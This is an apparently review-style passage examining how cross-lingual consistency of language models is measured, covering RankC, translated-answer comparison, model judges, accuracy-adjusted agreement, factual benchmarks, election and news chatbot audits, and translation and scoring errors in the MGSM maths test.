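With three candidates, even a complete reversal scores 0.21, because the top three always contain the same candidates. With ten, the minimum is close to zero. The score for two unrelated rankings is a more useful baseline. Their top $j$ lists share $j/N$ of their members on average, which gives a score of 0.47 for three candidates and 0.16 for ten. The lists in Qi and colleagues' test average just under ten candidates, so the 25% they report for BLOOM-3b is not far above what unrelated rankings would score.

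The top of the scale is also odd, because a model that gives the same first choice to every question in both languages can score as low as 0.79 with ten candidates if it ranks the other candidates differently. Qi and colleagues put this figure at about 0.63, because they count only the $P@1$ term, and they treat any score at or above that as highly consistent.

RankC penalises differences that no user would notice. In the second row of the table, the model answers "Rome" in both languages, yet the score drops by 0.12. RankC also doesn't account for how close the candidates' probabilities are. If the model gives Rome a probability of 0.41 and Paris 0.40 in one language, and the reverse in the other, the probabilities barely differ between languages, but the score falls from 1 to 0.33.

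RankC also needs a translated candidate list and access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chatbots. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) avoids the list by comparing the model's top five outputs from its whole vocabulary. Comparing only the top output gave similar results, so the other four added little in that case. RankC is still in use, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

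### Translating free text and comparing it

Most questions people ask chatbots don't come with a list of possible answers. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, asked a small Llama 3 model to explain Mendel's laws of inheritance. The English answer was 365 words long and covered three laws. The Hindi answer was 85 words long in translation, omitted most of what the English one covered, and got some of the rest wrong.

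To put a number on such differences, they propose to "translate then evaluate":

1. Ask the model the question in English and in another language $\ell$, giving answers $r_{\text{en}}$ and $r_\ell$.
2. Translate $r_\ell$ into English with a translation system $\mathcal{T}$.
3. Give both English texts to an evaluator $\mathcal{E}$, which can be any program that scores how well two English texts match.
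4. Average over the set of questions $X$:

$$\text{consistency}(\ell) \approx \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{E}\big(r_{\text{en}}(x),\, \mathcal{T}(r_\ell(x))\big).$$

The point of translating is that most evaluators work best in English and are less reliable in languages such as Gujarati.

For factual answers, Gupta and colleagues use an evaluator called FActScore, in which a language model splits one text into short claims and checks whether a second text supports each of them. The share of supported claims is the precision. If the English answer makes ten claims and the Hindi answer makes only two of them, the Hindi answer's precision is 2/2, a perfect score, although it leaves out the other eight. A model could therefore get high precision in every language by making very few claims.

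The remedy is to swap the texts. Recall is the share of the English answer's claims that the translated Hindi answer supports, here 2/10. Gupta and colleagues combine precision and recall with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$$F = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.2}{1.0 + 0.2} = 0.33.$$

An omission and a contradiction can still produce the same $F$. If both answers made three claims, shared one and contradicted each other on the other two, precision and recall would each be 1/3 and $F$ would again be 0.33. Contradictions seem much worse for a reader than omissions, so it makes sense to report precision and recall separately.

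The framework also depends on the translator. Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. The scores ranged from 0.86 (Japanese and Tamil) to 0.94 (Russian and Spanish). Native speakers rated the English translations of the models' answers 4.26 out of 5 on average for keeping the information. Translation therefore lowers scores somewhat, but probably too little to explain the lowest scores in the study, some of which were below 0.2.

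A larger gap is that the method doesn't measure how much answers differ when the same question is asked twice in the same language. Two separate English answers to "What are Mendel's laws?" would also include somewhat different facts, and the back-translation check doesn't show how different because it starts from a single English answer. Without that figure, it's hard to say how low a score must fall below 1 before the difference can be attributed to language. The method also uses the English answer as the reference, so a correct Hindi answer loses points wherever the English one is wrong.

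Evaluators can also compare the empathy of two answers. Gupta and colleagues did this for replies to people in distress, using three classifiers that detect whether a reply expresses warmth, shows understanding and asks about the person's feelings. Two replies agree if all three classifiers give the same results for both. Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, was much less consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash on facts but slightly more consistent on empathy, so a model can be consistent in tone without being consistent on facts.

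We can compare answers without translating them. Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, use LaBSE, a program that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They score each pair of answers by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This takes few resources, but the scores are hard to interpret. The correct answers, which agree by construction, averaged 0.849 when compared with each other across 12 languages. GPT-3.5's answers scored 0.706. The study doesn't report what unrelated answers would score, so it isn't clear how bad GPT-3.5's result is.

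Similarity of meaning is also not quite what is required. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 said in English and Spanish that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, but said in Chinese and Japanese that he plays for FC Barcelona. A measure of similarity will probably give these answers partial credit because both are famous European football clubs, even though the answers disagree.

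### A model as judge

The most flexible method is to ask another language model whether two answers agree. A model judge can accept "PSG" for "Paris Saint-Germain" and reject "FC Barcelona", and it doesn't need multiple-choice options. Some studies give the judge both answers at once, while others have it compare each answer with the gold answer, the one the test counts as correct. The second approach doesn't show whether two wrong answers match.

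In either case, someone has to decide what the judge should accept. Manev wrote rules for answers that are more or less specific than the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Christianity", the judge accepts "Catholicism" only if it can verify that the person is Catholic. If the gold answer is "Sunni Islam", the judge accepts "Islam", because the rules allow broad answers about religion and occupation. The judge rejects overly broad answers to questions about a capital or a country of citizenship.

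These rules are sensible, but another researcher could choose different ones and get a different consistency score from the same answers. They also show that agreement need not be transitive. A lenient judge might match "Catholicism" with "Christianity" and "Christianity" with "Protestantism", even though "Catholicism" and "Protestantism" conflict. The relation $\equiv$ then has the same defect as $\sim$.

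The judge is itself a multilingual language model, so its verdicts may also vary between languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges on parallel material in 25 languages. They showed the judges only gold answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". Agreement between verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3 (Fleiss' kappa) and was lowest for low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

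That figure is easy to misread. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 97.67% of the time and had a kappa of only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", two languages will match about 95% of the time by chance, which leaves kappa very little room. Working backwards from the formula gives:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
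| GPT-3.5 | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |

GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answer in two languages differed more often than GPT-3.5's, and it wrongly rejected more than three times as many answers. GPT-4o is still far more consistent by kappa, because its mistakes tended to fall on the same items in each language. Llama 3.3 is more worrying than either, since its verdict depended on the language for almost a third of pairs. We can't tell from these results how often the judges accept wrong answers, because Fu and Liu gave them no wrong answers to judge.

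A judge that is consistent across languages isn't always accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge was most consistent across languages (kappa 0.55) on a test where only 56% of its verdicts were right. On the test where it was most accurate (74%), its kappa was 0.24.

The best check is to compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings in each language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had reviewers rate 935 answers from nine models in six languages without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge, an open model built for multilingual marking, matched the reviewers 80.3% of the time, but its errors varied by language. On one set of free-text questions, it marked the same share of English answers correct as the reviewers did, but its share was 11 percentage points lower than theirs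 in Chinese and 14 points lower in Hindi. These three comparisons rest on about 50 answers per language.

A judge that is stricter in one language than in another makes a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one in seven correct Hindi answers but no correct English ones. A model that answers every question correctly in both languages will then look inconsistent on one question in seven.

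A judge that is too lenient hides real differences. On multiple-choice questions, Yeom and colleagues' judge passed 66% of answers, while the reviewers passed 38%, and it accepted 55 answers in which the model had picked the wrong option. Models were 3.8 points more accurate in English than in Hindi when the judge scored them. Checking which option each model had picked gave a gap of 19.8 points, so the judge would have hidden four fifths of the difference the study was meant to measure.

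People don't agree perfectly either, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026), two people and GPT-5.4-mini each picked the better answer in 48 pairs. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, and the model agreed with one person at 0.75 and the other at 0.54. This suggests the model is about as good a judge as a third person, though the sample is small.

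Many researchers skip such checks in the languages that need them most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers. In 23, researchers compared the judge with people or gold answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those used judges in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá. The survey recommends checking the judge on a sample in every target language and also using simpler measures where they exist. Even a careful study can fall short of this. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found that it classified them correctly, but their study covers 17 languages, so they checked an average of only about six verdicts per language.

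### Separating agreement from accuracy

Raw agreement tends to rise with accuracy, so a model can look more consistent just because it knows more.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, correct for this with a kappa whose chance level depends on accuracy. If the model's accuracies in the two languages are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and each question has $C$ options, then two unrelated models with those accuracies would agree at a rate of

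$$P_e = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{C-1}.$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. In one of their toy examples, a model answers six three-option questions in two languages. It gets the first five right in both and gives two different wrong answers to the last. Raw agreement is 0.83 and Cohen's kappa is 0.71, but the adjusted score is only 0.43. (Mishra and colleagues give 0.45, because their worked example leaves out the second term.)

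The adjustment becomes unstable for very accurate models. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 four-option questions right in each language. If its two errors fall on different questions, its answers agree 98% of the time, but its adjusted score is just below zero. If it gives the same wrong answer to the same question in both languages, the score is one. A single question can therefore move the score across almost its whole useful range, which is a serious drawback now that the best models answer nearly every question correctly on many tests.

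Mishra and colleagues' main version uses the model's probabilities for all the options instead of its single choice, which brings back the problem of repeat disagreement. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in both languages, with the correct option first, two answers drawn from these distributions would match less than half the time, and the score would be only 0.13. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the languages differ. In their experiments, larger and more accurate models still scored higher after the adjustment, which suggests that the link between accuracy and consistency isn't purely arithmetic.

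Diskind and colleagues take the different approach described earlier, which compares an old and a new method of getting answers from a model. With pairs of answers in groups $s$ (both correct, one correct or neither correct), the expected agreement weights the old method's match rate in each group by that group's share under the new method:

$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{match} \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(s).$$

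Any agreement above this is a gain in consistency that accuracy doesn't explain. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 100 pairs of answers:

| Group | Pairs, old | Matching, old | Pairs, new | Matching, expected | Matching, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One correct | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither correct | 30 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 100 | 64 | 69 |

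Agreement rises by 23 points. Accuracy accounts for 18 of them, and the other five are a separate gain.

In the table, all of that separate gain comes from the bottom row. This must happen whenever each question has one correct answer and the judge makes no mistakes. Two correct answers then always match, and a correct answer never matches a wrong one, so only pairs of wrong answers can either match or differ. The test therefore isolates mostly a tendency to give the same wrong answer in both languages, together with any errors by the judge.

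This may have happened in the actual study. The method that gained six points beyond accuracy has the model reason in the same set of languages, whatever the language of the question, and then takes a vote. That very likely makes the model repeat the same errors across languages more often. Having the model reason only in the language of the question gained just 1.7 points beyond accuracy. Diskind and colleagues also fitted a regression that holds the accuracy group fixed, and estimated that the voting method made the odds of a match about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary prompting.

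The test can mislead because the questions a better method still gets wrong aren't a random sample of those the old one got wrong. In the example, suppose the new method corrects ten of the 24 pairs in which both answers were wrong and didn't match, and leaves the other wrong pairs unchanged. Six of the 20 remaining wrong pairs still match, against an expected four. The test then shows a gain of two points, though no pair of wrong answers has become more consistent. Tracking individual questions from the old method to the new one would show how much of the gain arises this way.

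Diskind and colleagues write that "a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent". That is true only if each question has the same correct answer in every language. The question about uncles and surnames does not, because the correct answer is "it depends" in English and "no" for a *jiujiu* in Chinese. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in a test are like this. If a model answers every question correctly in both languages, its answers will match on only 90. If it gives the correct English answer in both languages, its answers will match on all 100, but 10 of the Chinese ones will be wrong.

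## How often do factual answers change with the language?

Most studies of factual answers report how accurate a model is in each language, and not how often its answers agree. If the questions are translation pairs with one correct answer each, the accuracies still set a minimum for the disagreement. Suppose a model answers a share $a_1$ of the questions correctly in one language and $a_2$ in the other. Then

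$$\text{share of questions with conflicting answers} \;\ge\; |a_1 - a_2|.$$

A model that scores 70% in English and 55% in Spanish must be right in English and wrong in Spanish on at least 15 of every 100 questions, and the real figure can be much higher. A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice in one language, but this doesn't raise the minimum, because a model with identical answer distributions in both languages has the same expected accuracy in both.

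These comparisons only work if the questions are the same in both languages. Otherwise, the Spanish questions may be harder, and the 15-point difference in accuracy would not be evidence that any answers contradict each other.

### Early tests

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers mostly tested factual knowledge by translating English fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of China is ___". On two of the tests that Qi and colleagues describe, X-FACTR (2020) and mLAMA (2021), models filled fewer than 10% of the blanks correctly in most languages, and did better only in English and a handful of other European languages. X-FACTR also measured how often mBERT, an early multilingual model, got the same facts right in two languages. The overlap was highest between English and Dutch, which are closely related. Of the facts mBERT got right in at least one of them, it got 34% right in both.

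GeoMLAMA (2022) tested language models on everyday knowledge that varies between countries. The best language for asking about a country was often not the country's own, so a model might answer a question about China more accurately in a language other than Chinese.

X-FACTR and mLAMA had different numbers of prompts in different languages, which made pairs of languages hard to compare. Qi and colleagues kept only the prompts that had translations in every language, which left 6,792 prompts in 17 languages and 3,070 in 53. Average consistency, measured by RankC, was low in all three kinds of model they tried. It was highest among western European languages and between Russian and Ukrainian. Vietnamese and Turkish also matched the European languages well, although they are unrelated to them and share only the Latin alphabet.

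In the same study, larger BLOOM models were more accurate but barely more consistent, although the largest had five times as many parameters as the smallest. Qi and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold for other models. Even the largest BLOOM model tested got three quarters of the prompts wrong, so the result is weak evidence about models that get most of them right.

### Facts recorded in one language

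A model can name the capital of France in 12 languages without transferring any knowledge between them, because its training text contains the fact in all 12. A test of common facts therefore can't distinguish a model that shares knowledge across languages from one that learned each fact separately in every language. ECLeKTic is a harder test because it is designed so that the model had only one language to learn each fact from.

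To build the question set, Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia, each with at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators then removed general-knowledge questions and those nobody could answer without the article. A machine translated the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations. These are translation pairs, though the annotators worked through English because checking a pair such as Hebrew and Korean directly is difficult.

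Goldman and colleagues report two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model is right both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language of the question. The transfer score counts only facts that the model got right in the source language, and gives the share of these that it also got right elsewhere. Dividing overall success by the transfer score shows how much the model knew to begin with:

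| Model | Right in source language (%) | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18 | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

The best models of early 2025 gave wrong answers in another language to about a third of the questions they answered correctly in the source language. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, at least 22 of every 100 comparisons between the source language and another had a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. The small open models transferred less between languages, but their main problem was failing to give the right answer in any language.

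Transfer depended heavily on the pair of languages. For Gemini 2.0 Pro it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), although the test has only 28 Portuguese questions and 16 German ones, so results for single pairs are noisy. As in Qi and colleagues' results, transfer was highest between languages that share a script. It was as high between Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, and the European languages as it was among the European languages themselves. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

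Bad translation of the questions can explain only a small part of the loss. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Naming the source language raised its overall success from 34.5% to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. With the article itself in the prompt, still in its source language, the model reached 94.3%. Nearly all the translated questions were therefore evidently clear enough to answer, and the model could put the answers into the right language.

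The test's weak point is its assumption that a model can't have learned a fact in a language whose Wikipedia has no article on it. A fact with no article in Korean may still appear on other Korean websites, and a model that learned it there hasn't transferred it from another language. If this happens often, real transfer is lower than the scores suggest.

Goldman and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. Overall success rose with almost every increase in size, but the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a model five times larger scored only about seven points higher. The BLOOM result was similar, but this test was much harder and the models were far more capable.

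### Asking about a country in its own language

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked a simpler kind of question: which country does this person or thing belong to? They picked 13 languages and one country for each, such as Saudi Arabia for Arabic and Kenya for Swahili, and collected about 800 cities, artists, festivals, politicians and the like. Google Translate produced the 13 versions of each question and the researchers checked them by hand, so these are translation pairs.

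They tested 14 open models and compared error rates when the question was in the country's own language with error rates when it wasn't:

| Model | Errors in the country's language (%) | Errors in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 12.9 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 31.5 | 63.7 |

Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for each language.

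The figures don't quite establish that models know some facts in one language but not in another, because a model can use the language of the question to guess the answer. Suppose a model knows 80% of the facts equally well in every language and, when it doesn't know, names the country where the question's language is spoken. On questions whose answer is Saudi Arabia, it makes no errors in Arabic and gets 20% wrong in English. Its answers change with the language, even though it knows nothing extra in Arabic. Questions with years or names as answers would avoid this problem.

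Model size helped more here than on ECLeKTic. The gap between the two error rates fell from about 21 points for Llama 3 8B to 7.5 for Llama 3 70B. The relative gap shrank less. The smaller model was nearly six times as likely to be wrong in other languages as in the country's own, and the larger model was still four times as likely.

Aggarwal and colleagues' own transfer score depends only on how close the two average error rates are, so it can miss inconsistency completely.

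### Common facts in 13 languages

CLIKE is a set of ordinary Wikidata facts in 13 languages. Its questions are about things that the Wikipedia in the question's language also covers, so the model should have had a chance to learn each fact in that language. The versions of a question are translations of each other because they express the same triple. The table below shows the recall that Diskind and colleagues reported in June 2026 when a model simply answered in the language of the question. The last column is calculated from their standard errors.

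| Language | Correct (%) | Questions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 68.2 | 450 |
| English | 66.5 | 1,800 |
| Spanish | 66.5 | 1,800 |
| Hindi | 65.1 | 200 |
| French | 64.4 | 1,900 |
| Italian | 63.8 | 1,900 |
| Ukrainian | 53.6 | 1,100 |
| Russian | 50.2 | 2,100 |
| Hebrew | 49.4 | 1,300 |
| Bengali | 44.4 | 400 |
| Arabic | 43.3 | 1,500 |
| Japanese | 39.3 | 1,700 |
| Chinese | 37.3 | 1,600 |

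The study covers six models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast), but the results table doesn't show which one produced these figures. They appear to come from a single model, because the question counts add up to nearly 18,000, the size of the whole question set, and pooling six models would have given much smaller standard errors.

The counts also explain the strange order. Hindi seems level with English, but it has about a ninth as many questions, presumably because far fewer of the subjects have Hindi articles. Those that do are probably the famous ones, which any model would find easier. The same may be true of Bulgarian. Chinese and Japanese have nearly as many questions as English but score 27 to 29 points lower. Neither language is short of training text, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

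The model already had most of the knowledge that seemed to be missing. When Diskind and colleagues let it choose a language to reason in before answering, its score rose from 39.3% to 70.6% in Japanese and from 66.5% to 74.3% in English, narrowing the gap from 27 points to four.

On these facts, the baseline gave matching answers in only 49.8% of pairs, which is low for questions about common facts. However, this figure isn't adjusted for how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated in one language. Some pairs would have differed for that reason, because the researchers ran the models at their default settings, which for most meant a temperature of 1.0.

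### Chatbots with and without a search engine

The models discussed so far had to answer from memory. Many people now use chatbots that search the web first, which might remove the differences between answers in different languages.

Older tests of chatbots found large gaps between languages. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked GPT-3.5 over 2,000 medical questions in English and in translation. According to Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*, published in early 2024, 10% of its English answers were unacceptable, compared with 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and 45% in Hindi. GPT-3.5 also did most of the marking, with people rechecking only a portion, and one of the lead researchers said that poor translation into Chinese and Hindi could account for some of the errors. The model is long obsolete, and the figures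 are useful mainly as a starting point.

Later in 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* described a test of five models on the same 25 election questions in English and Spanish. Fortune (2024) reported that 43% of the English answers and more than half of the Spanish ones contained incorrect information.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran the most thorough test on election questions since then, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked six models, with web search switched on, 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" They asked each question in English and in Spanish. Analysts compared the answers with official sources and counted an answer as good only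 if it was accurate and complete.

| Model | Good answers in English (%) | Fall in Spanish (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 23 |

Across all six, 71% of English answers and 55% of Spanish answers were good. The questions are translation pairs with small differences. For example, the English version asks how to "cure" a provisional ballot, an American legal term, while the Spanish version explains that this means correcting the ballot so that it counts, which should, if anything, have made the Spanish question easier.

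By the rule at the start of this section, only one answer is good in at least 16 of every 100 pairs. Most of the difference came from omissions. The Spanish answers more often had the main point right but left out a deadline, or the option of a provisional ballot for voters without identification. Outdated or false answers rose by less, from 12% to 18%, so the minimum for factual conflict is about six in 100 pairs. Omissions still matter, because a voter who never hears about a deadline can lose their vote.

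De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once in each language, so they couldn't measure how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again in the same language. With 900 answers per language, a gap of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 gave only 150 of those answers per language, so a fall of seven points could easily be partly due to chance.

They also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims about election fraud. Here the language made almost no difference. The models rejected the claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models do well on these claims because journalists and fact-checkers have written so much about them. Much less has been written about how Ohio treats a voter who missed the deadline for changing their address.

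In the other large study of current chatbots, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on news over 14 days in February 2026. Every day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), based on that day's articles. With web search on, the chatbots got between 88.9% and 91.3% right in five of the languages and 79.3% in Hindi, the worst language for every one of them. Without GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

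The BBC's regional services write their own articles, so the Hindi and English questions are about different events and aren't translations of each other. Nobody asked the Hindi questions in English. The audit therefore shows unequal accuracy, but it can't show that any chatbot contradicted itself. Part of the gap comes from the choice of stories, because BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots got questions on those topics wrong more often in every language. Suzgun and colleagues report that the Hindi gap shrinks but doesn't close when they compare questions on the same topic.

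Over 70% of the errors in the audit came from the search step, where the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source from the one the question was based on. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English industry site that gave 10–12%. The audit counts this as an error, although the chatbot reported its source correctly and it isn't obvious which figure is right. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site.

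Searching can therefore create a difference between languages even if the underlying model has none. Whether the chatbot searches at all also matters a great deal. In the election study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

### How far has the gap closed?

No one has run the same test on each generation of models since 2020, so the trend has to be inferred from different tests. Differences in method can't explain all of the change. The early models failed on more than 90% of prompts in most languages, while the chatbots in the news audit were right about 90% of the time in Arabic, Russian and Turkish, within two and a half points of their score in English. Those chatbots had a search engine and five answer options. In a one-day trial without the options, overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

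Accuracy on general knowledge questions differs only slightly among the larger European languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* has 3,300 four-option quiz questions in six of these languages, all translation pairs. On these questions, 30 open models averaged 51% in English and French and between 45% and 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. A model's training languages made a visible difference. Velvet 14B, which had no training in Dutch, scored 43% in Dutch and at least 51% in the other five languages. The strongest models tended to do best in French, perhaps because the questions come from a quiz site with a large French collection.

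The subject of the question mattered more than its language. The models were good at history, geography and mathematics, and weak on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Encyclopedias are likely to cover the sphere in several languages.

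The best predictor of a gap seems to be whether people have written the answer down in the language of the question. This would explain why Spanish, with vastly more text online than Turkish, had a gap of 16 points on American election rules while Turkish had almost none on Turkish news, since the details of voting in Ohio are mostly in English and the Turkish news was in Turkish. It also fits ECLeKTic, which uses facts chosen for a mismatch between the language of the question and the language of the source. The comparison between Spanish and Turkish is loose, because the election study required complete answers in free text and the news audit was multiple choice. Nor does this explanation account for Hindi, where the articles existed in the language of the question and the chatbots still didn't find them, or for the low scores for Chinese and Japanese on CLIKE.

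Larger and newer models narrow the gap mostly by knowing more in every language. There is less evidence that they are also better at transferring a fact from one language to another. On ECLeKTic, that ability had nearly stopped improving with model size, and the best models tested date from early 2025. The newest models in any of these studies were current in June 2026, and neither of the two recent chatbot studies includes a language like Swahili or Nepali. von Rad and colleagues have since released a parallel set of 60,000 Wikidata facts in 12 languages, which would make it easier to ask each new model the same questions.

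## How much of the difference comes from faulty translation and scoring?

Unless the translations and the marking are both correct, a gap in accuracy between two languages doesn't show that a model contradicts itself. A mistranslated question may have a different correct answer, and a marking program can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. On one well-known mathematics test, these two faults caused almost the whole gap for the strongest models. They also affect factual tests, but probably explain much less of the gap there.

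### A gap that nearly vanished

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 English word problems that professional translators translated into ten other languages in 2022. Every answer is a whole number, so scoring should be easy. The developers of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek have all reported results on it.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google ran 11 models on the test with a widely used marking script (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025). GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Taken at face value, these scores mean that it gave conflicting answers to at least 44 of the 250 questions. The French score was odd, though, because the model scored 95.2% in Swahili, which has far less training text.

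Much of the trouble lay in the script, which extracted a model's answer in four steps:

1. Find a fixed keyword, such as "Answer" in English, and discard everything before it.
2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last remaining number, treating a full stop as a decimal point.
4. Remove any zeros at the end of the decimals.

The script handles English number formats correctly. But French replies may use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so it turned "2.000" (two thousand) into 2 and "18,00" into 1800.

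Peter and colleagues wrote a new script that takes the last number in the reply and allows for these conventions. GPT-5's French score rose ten points to 90.0% with no change to the questions. They attribute the gain to number formats, but the old script also marked wrong any reply that lacked the keyword, so some of the gain may come from fixing that. German punctuates numbers the same way, yet the new script didn't change any German scores.

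In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the old scoring script marked wrong. Converting the digits was the main reason its Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 86.4%.

Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points to GPT-5's French score. English gained two points, because some of the original questions were faulty as well. That left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions. The table shows how far each repair went for a few other pairs of model and language:

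| Model and language | Original score (%) | New script (%) | New script and corrected questions (%) | Gap to English, before (points) | Gap to English, after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, Telugu | 86.4 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
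| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The last row is a counterexample. GPT OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, got nearly everything right in English but still failed almost a fifth of the corrected questions in Swahili, so most of its gap did not come from faulty translation or scoring.

### The faulty questions and their repair

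In one problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs only 60% of the price. The German version has "each additional glass" instead. Four glasses would cost $16 in English (5 + 3 + 5 + 3) and $14 in German (5 + 3 + 3 + 3). In another problem, the question is how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, but the German version leaves out the "not". A model that reads German well and answers both German questions as written would be marked wrong on both.

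Some English questions had no single correct answer. In one, the task is to work out how many souvenir T-shirts a 34-year-old man has if he has taken four holidays a year since he was 23. The answer depends on whether the first and last years both count. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions.

To find mistranslations, they looked for questions that most of the strong models failed in a given language. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated each one, and Gemini also checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If the models still failed when given the new version, the researchers repeated the process or, where the English seemed ambiguous, reworded the English.

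This procedure can remove a real gap along with a false one. Suppose the strong models fail 20 Telugu questions. Ten are mistranslated, and the other ten are translated correctly but are harder for the models in Telugu. The procedure rewrites all 20 until the models can solve them, so the gap disappears even though half of it was real. It also misses errors that don't stop the models from solving a question. In one German question, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended meaning, and Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question themselves.

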